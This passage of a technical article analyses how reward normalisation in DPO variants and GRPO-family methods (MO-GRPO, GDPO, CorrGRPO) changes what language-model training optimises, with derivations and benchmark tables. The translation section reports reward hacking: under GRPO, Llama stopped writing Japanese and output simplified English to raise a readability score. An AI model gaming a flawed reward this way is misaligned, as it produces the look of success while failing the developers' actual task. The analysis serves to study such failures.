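The comparisons constrain only the difference between the implied rewards of the two answers, so both rewards can fall together. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain one comparison, in which B beats A. A policy with probabilities of 0.28, 0.42 and 0.30 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, because both double the ratio of B's probability to A's. But the second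 policy mostly gives C, which never appears in the data.

Their remedy penalises changes in the total probability of the two compared responses:

λ(log[(π̄(chosen) + π̄(rejected))/(π̄_ref(chosen) + π̄_ref(rejected))])².

The bars mean that each response's probability is raised to the power 1/length, which gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Im's team describes this as normalising the reward, but a language model's probabilities already add up to one, so the penalty limits how much probability can move between the compared responses and all the others. It makes the implied rewards of a pair less likely to rise or fall together. This is a drawback when both responses are excellent, because a good policy should then raise both.

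The modified method, N-DPO, also divides each response's implied reward by the response's length. This changes the unit of reward, and the chosen values of β were 33 to 300 times larger than for DPO. Because responses differ in length, the division also changes the ratios between reward gaps, which no choice of β can undo.

Im and colleagues compared the methods on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The benchmark columns show the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points:

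| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO did better on every model, although the relative length-adjusted gain for Llama was about 15 per cent, below the paper's claim of more than 20. To isolate the penalty's effect, the researchers also ran N-DPO with λ set to zero, which leaves only the division by length. Adding the penalty raised the length-adjusted win rates by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The N-DPO scores in that comparison differ from those in the main results by up to 4.4 points, so the size of the penalty's effect is uncertain. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, a related method without a reference policy, improved the win rate for OLMo but slightly lowered it for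 Mistral and Llama.

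## Normalising rewards within a group of sampled answers

Developers can remove the arbitrary unit of reward by standardising rewards separately for each prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this at every update. It samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the others, so the zero and unit of that prompt's rewards have no effect on training. But standardising also changes what training maximises and can reverse which of two policies scores higher.

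### The advantage formula

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, gives the calculation for one prompt:

1. Sample a group of *G* responses from the current policy.
2. Give each response a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The result is the response's advantage:

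*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. The group's mean reward replaces the baseline that PPO gets from its critic.

Suppose four responses score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying every reward by 3 and adding 7 gives 13, 19, 25 and 31, with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 6.71. The advantages stay the same. In general, changing *r* to *ar* + *b* multiplies both the difference from the mean and the standard deviation by *a*, and *b* disappears when the mean is subtracted.

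The values of *a* and *b* can differ between prompts, so GRPO's advantages don't depend on the constants that a Bradley–Terry fit leaves undetermined, or on differences in unit between prompts. Shrinking the rewards on half the prompts, which slowed training for Razin's team, would leave the advantages unchanged. Many versions of the formula add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the invariance slightly inexact for very small rewards. The invariance applies only to the total reward, so rescaling one of several rewards before adding them can still change the result.

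GRPO also removes differences in scale that developers want to keep. If they multiply all rewards on medical prompts by 5 because mistakes there are more serious, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the 5. The division can also magnify tiny differences. In a group of two, rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 give advantages of −1 and 1, the same as rewards of 0 and 100.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

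In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, the mean reward is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The rewards in a very large group of sampled answers have almost exactly this mean and standard deviation.

Without the division, each update moves the policy in the direction that raises *p* fastest, which is the gradient ∇*p*. Dividing every advantage by the standard deviation changes this to

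∇*p*/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*. The derivative of arcsin *z* is 1/√(1 − *z*²), and the derivative of √*p* is 1/(2√*p*). By the chain rule, the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p* is therefore

2 × 1/√(1 − *p*) × 1/(2√*p*) = 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* over the prompts, where *p* is the policy's success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of *p* itself. The derivative of 2 arcsin √*p* is the weight that training gives to a small improvement in *p*. It is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 10 or 90 per cent, and 7.1 at 2 per cent.

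Suppose a policy solves one prompt 50 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Limited training allows it either to raise the first to 62 per cent or to raise the second to 10 per cent. The table includes two other training rules that Davis and Recht analyse:

| Training rule | What it maximises | Gain from 50% to 62% | Gain from 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | *p* | 0.12 | 0.08 |
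| GRPO with very large groups | 2 arcsin √*p* | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Average over the correct samples only | log *p* (approximately) | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) (approximately) | 0.49 | 1.69 |

Raising the first prompt's success rate is better on the plain scale, and raising the second's is better on the other three. The reward is 1 or 0 in every row, and the training algorithm causes the reversal by changing the scale. A developer can't cause or undo it by applying an increasing transformation to the reward, because with only two reward values any such transformation is a positive affine change.

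With only one prompt, the bend makes no difference, because raising *p* always raises 2 arcsin √*p*. Davis and Recht add that it wouldn't change the best policy for a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly every time. They see no reason to prefer any of these scales to the plain success rate, and liken the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually give similar results. The choice should matter little if the model will eventually solve nearly everything, but if training stops well before that, the scale can determine which problems the model learns to solve.

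### Small groups

Developers commonly sample 8 or 16 responses per prompt, which is far from a very large group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a group of any size. If *k* of the *G* answers are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*,

and GRPO's update for the prompt equals σ times a direction. The direction is the average gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers, minus the same average for the wrong ones. Without the division, the update is σ² times the same direction. The last two columns of this table give these multipliers for a group of 8:

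| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | σ (with division) | σ² (without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group still has the largest multiplier after the division, which only narrows the gap. For a group of eight with one correct answer, the multiplier rises from 44 per cent of the evenly split group's to 66 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, claims instead that the division makes almost unanimous groups count most and evenly split ones count least. The rare answer in a lopsided group does get a large advantage, but the other seven get small ones.

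If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. For a prompt with success rate *p* and a group of *G* answers, the probability of this is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, which is 85 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent and *G* is 8. A variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples replacements.

Small groups therefore weaken the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts. As *p* approaches zero, the weight on a small improvement approaches √(*G* − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of 8, instead of growing without limit. In groups of two or three, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so with right-or-wrong rewards the division only changes the size of the updates. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups also changes the verdict in the example above:

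| Group size | Gain from 50% to 62% | Gain from 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Very large | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The ranking matches the plain success rate with groups of 8 but reverses with groups of 16. A developer who doubles the group size to reduce noise in the updates may therefore also change which improvement training favours.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters for realistic problems using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculate that, for very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent supply 13.9 per cent of the training signal without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, the division raised that share only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent.

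The simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter had reached 99 per cent with the division and 88 per cent without it. This is weak evidence that the division helps real models with hard problems. Each artificial prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one never reduced success on another. Dividing by σ, which is never above 0.5, also at least doubles every update unless developers lower the learning rate, so some of the gap may reflect faster learning on all prompts.

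### Rewards with more than two values

Vojnovic and Yun analyse GRPO for rewards of any kind. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, so the size of the difference between their rewards doesn't affect training. As the group size grows, the objective approaches the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards.

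These objectives can favour different responses when rewards are uncertain. Suppose response A earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while response B always earns 1. A's expected reward is 4, so very large groups favour A. But in a pair with one of each, B earns more 60 per cent of the time, so groups of two favour B. Subtracting the mean without dividing would favour A in both cases. In the mixed pair, A's average advantage would be half the difference in expected rewards, or 1.5.

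The group size at which the preference switches depends on how often the policy gives each response. If it gives each response half the time, B's average advantage is 0.10 in groups of two, 0.01 in groups of four and −0.40 in very large groups. If it gives A only once in a thousand responses, a group of 16 that contains A nearly always has one A and 15 Bs. A's advantage is then 3.87 if it earns 10 and −3.87 if it earns nothing, so its average advantage is about −0.77. Training therefore discourages A even though its expected reward is four times B's. A group counts as large only if it usually contains many examples of each response being compared.

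### The policy that GRPO settles on

GRPO also subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and Vojnovic and Yun derive the policy at which training stops changing. Write *Ā*(*y*) for the average advantage that response *y* receives under that policy. Every response that the policy still gives satisfies

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*)/(1 − *Ā*(*y*)/β).

The ordinary KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(*r*/β). GRPO's optimum differs partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and partly because of its penalty. GRPO estimates KL(π‖π_ref) from samples, and the estimate is right on average when the samples come from the policy being trained. But training follows the estimate's gradient, which matches the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two policies in reverse order.

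In the earlier example, the reference policy gives answer B 10 per cent of the time, B has a higher reward than A, and β is 1. The table shows B's share after training for three sizes of reward gap:

| Reward gap | KL-penalised optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.0% | 31.6% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 31.6% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 31.6% | 59.2% |

GRPO's result doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but it also doesn't depend on the size of the gap. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in the TRL training library, B's share rises to 96 per cent with groups of two and 99.9 per cent with very large groups. At the KL-penalised optimum with the same β, it would rise only to 10.2 per cent. If the gap of 0.001 is just an error in the reward model, GRPO still trains the policy to choose B almost every time.

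Vojnovic and Yun also show how to recover the ordinary KL-penalised optimum, except that the reward is multiplied by 1 − 1/*G*, or seven eighths with groups of 8. Developers would have to stop dividing by the standard deviation and correct the penalty by weighting each sample by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

### Removing the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Zichen Liu and co-authors proposed it in 2025 because they found that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. They also removed a division by response length, which encourages long wrong answers because each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer.

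DeepSeek has also dropped the standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* both include it in the formula for the advantage, but in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the advantage is only the reward minus the group's mean. The report doesn't explain the change, and its formula still divides by length. It also adopts a correction to the KL penalty of the same form as Vojnovic and Yun's, because the old estimate gave some tokens very large weights and made training unstable. The two changes bring the objective close to ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

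The best argument for removing the division is that training then optimises the average reward or success rate, which is what developers usually report. Removing it also preserves deliberate differences in stakes between prompts and keeps updates small when rewards differ only slightly.

The drawback of not dividing by the group's standard deviation is that the unit of reward matters again. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of training. Fixed rules supplied the rewards for some tasks, and a model that graded answers against a rubric supplied them for others. If one kind of task has rewards from 0 to 10 and another has rewards from 0 to 1, the same improvement as a fraction of the range produces updates ten times larger on the first. Developers therefore have to choose these ranges deliberately.

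### Keeping the division

Lambert points out that without the division, a question with only a few correct answers in its group has less influence. Those answers may be especially useful because they show the model how to do something it usually fails at. A developer who wants a model to solve more kinds of problem, rather than solve familiar ones more reliably, may want the extra weight. This is a reason to give progress on hard problems more weight than it has in the success rate, but it doesn't show that 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the right amount.

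Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that hard prompts get too little credit whether or not advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the success rate is 5 per cent and the group size is 8. A correct answer's reward exceeds the policy's true mean by 0.95. But the answer also raises its own group's mean, so its advantage before division averages only 0.83. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. Yang, Chen and colleagues report better results on five mathematics benchmarks when they give hard prompts more weight.

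Their term "bias" applies only when groups whose answers all receive the same reward are excluded. They acknowledge that the advantage is correct on average over all groups. When developers subtract the mean and keep every group, the average update already points in the direction that raises the success rate. Giving hard prompts more weight may help, but it moves training further from maximising the plain success rate.

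### Measured effects on a trained model

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, measured how the division changed a trained language model's final policy. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, to choose one of four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a diversity bonus equal to the share of the other responses in its group that chose a different option. There was no KL penalty. The table shows how often the policy chose the best option, with predictions from theory in the rows without a trained model:

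| Group size | Source | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Predicted | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | Trained model | 87.8% | 69.5% |
| 6 | Predicted | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| 8 | Trained model | 79.7% | 71.7% |

The trained models came within about a percentage point of the predictions for groups of four and eight. The division reduced the best option's share by 18 points with groups of four and 8 points with groups of eight, but the predicted effect with groups of six was almost zero. A developer could not correct for the division with a simple rule such as assuming that it always makes the policy more varied.

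Subtracting the mean had a large effect of its own. The policy that earns the most total reward for its group chooses the best option only 54 per cent of the time, so all these versions of GRPO chose it too often. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus, because they either differ from each other or match, so subtracting the mean removes the bonus entirely. The trained model always chose the best option, even when the bonus was five times larger. The bonus keeps only 1/3 of its intended weight in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight. Subtracting a group's mean is harmless unless a response's reward also depends on the other responses in the group.

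Gao and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. With groups of four, the squared error was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it, compared with 0.197 before training. The difference between the two versions is smaller than the largest difference they saw between repeated runs (0.042), so it isn't good evidence that the division made the model worse.

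The four-option experiment is stronger evidence because the theory predicted its results closely, but it applies only to rewards of this kind. With fixed rewards for each option, no bonus and no KL penalty, GRPO would eventually choose the best option every time, with or without the division.

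## Combining several rewards in one system

Developers often want one system to be helpful, safe, accurate and brief at the same time. The usual method is to give each quality its own reward and train on a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

The weights are exchange rates between rewards, so they mean little without the units. Suppose answer P scores 3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, answer Q scores 4 and 0.4, and both weights are 1. The table shows the totals when the developer records safety as a fraction and as a percentage:

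| Safety scale | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | Q |
| 0 to 100 | 93 | 44 | P |

Changing the unit of the safety reward so that every score is 100 times larger has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 100. The developer would have to lower the weight to 0.01 to get the original ranking back. Adding a constant to every safety score doesn't affect the ranking here, because it changes both totals by the same amount.

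A reward's effective weight in training depends on its stated weight multiplied by its spread among the answers being compared, so a reward with a wide scale can still have little influence. For example, if every answer the policy gives scores between 95 and 96 for safety, helpfulness will usually decide which answer has the highest total.

### Spread and influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out this influence for GRPO, which adds the rewards together before it standardises the total within each group of answers. In very large groups, the correlation between reward *i* and the advantage is

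(σᵢ² + *X*ᵢ)/(σσᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i*, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and *X*ᵢ is the sum of the covariances between reward *i* and the other rewards. The numerator is the covariance between reward *i* and the total. Standardising the total doesn't change its correlation with anything, so the formula also applies when developers don't divide the total by its standard deviation.

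If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10, so their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. The reward with the smaller spread has very little effect on the advantage.

The result is worse when rewards conflict. If the same two rewards correlate at −0.5, the smaller one correlates at −0.33 with the advantage. Answers that score well on the smaller reward then tend to get negative advantages, so training discourages them even though that reward has a positive weight.

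MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them. In the uncorrelated example, both rewards then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With *K* uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√*K*.

However, rewards with equal spreads don't always have equal influence. Suppose a developer uses three rewards, and two of them are copies of the same score. After standardising, the duplicated score counts twice, so each copy has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third reward has a correlation of 0.45.

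### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara's team trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score that compares a translation with a reference translation. The other, jReadability, measures how easy Japanese text is to read. Its scores varied more than BLEURT's during training. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training:

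| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
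| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered translation quality in all three models. Llama eventually stopped using Japanese characters. It answered one prompt with a simplified English version of the source sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. MO-GRPO's translation of the same sentence scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

In the table, MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen's scores on either reward, yet the judge preferred the trained model's translations 88.8 per cent of the time. The judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures well.

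A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, separates the effect of scale from a flaw in the reward. The readability score rewarded text that wasn't in Chinese. Before training, 14.7 per cent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. When the team added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. The win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent for GRPO, but only from 71.7 to 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. The penalty therefore removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage, which had come from limiting the damage done by a badly designed reward.

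### The order of operations

Several methods use the same ingredients in a different order:

- GRPO adds the rewards, subtracts the group's mean total, and divides by the standard deviation of the total.
- MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's own group mean, divides by that reward's standard deviation, and then adds the results.
- GDPO does the same as MO-GRPO, then standardises the sums across all the prompts in the batch. This keeps updates from growing when developers add more rewards.
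- CorrGRPO adds the rewards and subtracts the mean total, as GRPO does, but divides by a number based only on the correlations between the rewards.

GDPO and MO-GRPO remove each reward's unit, so they can rank a group of answers differently from the plain sum. GDPO's extra step doesn't change that ranking, because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. GRPO and CorrGRPO keep the sum's ranking, including its hidden weights.

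*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues for standardising each reward separately, using an example with two answers and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. (The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers, would give −1 and 1.) Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now wins on both rewards. GDPO's summed advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 when the answers differ on one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 when the same answer wins on both.

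Subtracting the mean without dividing also distinguishes these cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu's team replies that GDPO produces more distinct advantage values in larger groups, but their example of three answers doesn't support this. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 on one quality and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1. They claim that GDPO gives these answers nonzero advantages, but the two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites, so each answer's scores add up to zero.

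A combined reward with more distinct values isn't necessarily better. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last fails on both. Adding the two rewards scores the first three equally. Standardising each reward before adding them gives the correct answer 0.73 and the well-formatted ones 0.42, because only one answer was correct. If three answers had been correct and only one well formatted, good formatting could have earned more than correctness. The distinction depends on which success is rarer in the group, which a developer may not want.

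### Tool use and mathematics

Liu's team trained models to call external software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
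| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0 per cent format score is probably due in part to the rewards' different scales. Two answers that differ only in format have total rewards 1 apart, while a completely right answer and a completely wrong one can be 6 apart. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both pairs the same advantages. Without that division, the format pair has only a sixth as much influence as the other pair. But the model followed the format less often than before training, which weak influence alone can't explain. It must also have found ways to raise correctness that broke the format.

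For mathematics, both rewards were 0 or 1. The model earned one for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
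| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and followed the length limit better. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, it broke the limit less often in all 15 comparisons, and it was more accurate in 10 and tied in one. The evidence that GDPO controls length better is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

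Changing the stated weights had less effect than a developer might expect. Liu's team kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, the share of answers over the length limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the length weight reached 0.25.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since writing less is easier than solving harder problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes too. In a group where every answer is correct, or every answer is wrong, only the length reward varies. Halving that reward's weight also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO applies the weights after standardising, which avoids this cancellation, so difficulty is the better explanation there.

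The team had more success when it gave the length reward only to correct answers. With equal weights, the original sum gave one point each to a long correct answer and a short wrong answer, whereas the new rule gives the wrong answer nothing. With GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its score before training, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and the share over the limit from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. Lowering the length weight also had a steadier effect than it did with the original sum. Because the new rule changes what the developer asks for, its success is evidence for stating priorities directly, not for any particular scale.

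### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted sum because it contains the developer's chosen weights, but they object to GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of the total is the sum of the rewards' variances and covariances, so rewards with large spreads largely determine it. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation and divides by the square root of their sum.

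For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO divides by 5.10 and CorrGRPO divides by √2 (1.41). Each CorrGRPO advantage is therefore 3.6 times GRPO's, but the order of the answers within the group is the same. The multiplier varies between groups, so CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts. If a developer accidentally includes the same reward twice, the sum doubles, but CorrGRPO divides it by 2, which cancels the duplication.

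CorrGRPO's divisor has no unit, so multiplying every reward by 10 makes every advantage 10 times larger. The same multiplication leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

Hu's team compared the methods on programming tasks, using seven rewards with stated weights from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. The table gives the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks:

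| Qwen2.5-Coder model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every model size. Its largest gain over GDPO was on LeetCodeDataset, the source of the training problems, where the 7B model solved 24.1 per cent of the 228 test problems, compared with 16.2 per cent with GDPO, a difference of 18 problems. GDPO was clearly better than GRPO only at the largest size, so its advantage in Liu's experiments didn't carry over reliably to this task.

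The results weaken the claim that equalising the rewards is necessary, since the best method here ranks the responses in each group exactly as GRPO does. They don't establish that the correlations caused the gain. With these weights, and if no two rewards are negatively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most about 0.3 times as large as GRPO's. Smaller updates could account for some of the gain, although the optimiser may cancel part of the difference in size. When Hu and colleagues added their divisor to GDPO's final step, the average fell from 48.9 to 48.2 per cent.

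### When a third answer changes the winner

Separate standardising has a side effect that the plain sum doesn't have. Suppose answer X scores 10 and 0 on two rewards, while answer Y scores 6 and 1. The policy samples them together with a third answer, and the developer standardises each reward over the group of three:

| Third answer | X's total | Y's total | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 and 0.5 | 0.85 − 1.22 = −0.37 | 0.55 + 1.22 = 1.78 | Y |
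| 8 and −9 | 1.22 + 0.59 = 1.82 | −1.22 + 0.82 = −0.41 | X |

X and Y have the same raw scores in both rows. In the first row, the score of −20 raises the standard deviation of the first reward to 13.3, so X's lead of 4 points on that reward becomes 0.30 standard deviations. The second reward has a standard deviation of 0.41, so Y's lead of 1 point becomes 2.45 standard deviations. In the second row, the score of −9 raises the standard deviation of the second reward instead.

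If the standard deviations are *s*₁ and *s*₂, X's total minus Y's is

4/*s*₁ − 1/*s*₂.

X therefore wins whenever *s*₁ is less than four times *s*₂. The plain sum is 10 for X and 7 for Y, so X wins in both groups.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that MO-GRPO preserves the order of preferences when a developer applies a positive affine transformation to any of the rewards. The proof is correct, but it compares rankings of the same group of answers, so it doesn't guarantee that two answers keep their order when the rest of the group changes.

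Larger groups reduce the influence of any single answer, because each reward's standard deviation within the group is closer to its standard deviation across all the policy's answers. But the policy changes during training, which changes how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. X might score higher than Y early in training and lower later, even if the reward models and stated weights stay the same.

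### Whether rewards should have equal influence

The main argument for equalising spreads is that the original spreads are usually accidental. A Bradley–Terry score might run from −5 to 5 and a readability formula from 0 to 1, but nobody chose that ratio to reflect priorities. Giving the rewards equal influence is then a sensible starting point, and it saves developers from searching for weights by trial and error.

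Standardising can also remove differences in spread that a developer intended. If a developer multiplies a safety reward by 10 before standardising, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 10. Applying the weight afterwards avoids this, but the weight then expresses the value of one standard deviation of safety rather than one point. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal coefficients are a poor choice when safety matters more than style or when one reward model is less reliable than another, but they leave the choice of weights to future work.

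Their experiment on following general instructions illustrates the drawback. One reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. On Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. The researchers consider this the right outcome because both goals matter. But a developer who mainly wanted more helpful answers and cared only mildly about length would disagree.

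Equalising can also magnify noise, as GRPO's division does with a single reward. If three answers to a harmless question get safety scores of 0.990, 0.991 and 0.992 only because of small errors in the classifier, those errors count as much as the differences between helpfulness scores of 1, 5 and 9.

Standardising can help, however, when a reward's large spread is noise. Ichihara's team tested this with 50 simulated actions and three rewards. Each reward was an action's true value plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The middle reward also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest one. Under GRPO, the noisiest reward dominated the total. MO-GRPO gave more influence to the accurate rewards and found a good policy faster. Whether standardising helps therefore depends on whether a reward's spread comes mostly from real differences in quality or from errors, which a developer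 can't determine from the spread alone.

### Fixed reference figures

Developers can give rewards a common scale without letting it change from group to group. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this for a medical question-answering model built at Alibaba, whose rewards included simple rule checks and the open-ended scores of reward models. They standardised each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, taken from the starting policy's answers, and clipped the results to a range such as −5 to 5.

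With fixed figures, the ranking of X and Y no longer depends on the third answer. If the two rewards have reference standard deviations of 8 and 1, X's total minus Y's is 4/8 − 1 = −0.5, so Y scores higher in every group. Xu and colleagues chose fixed figures to keep updates stable early in training, when the policy changes quickly.

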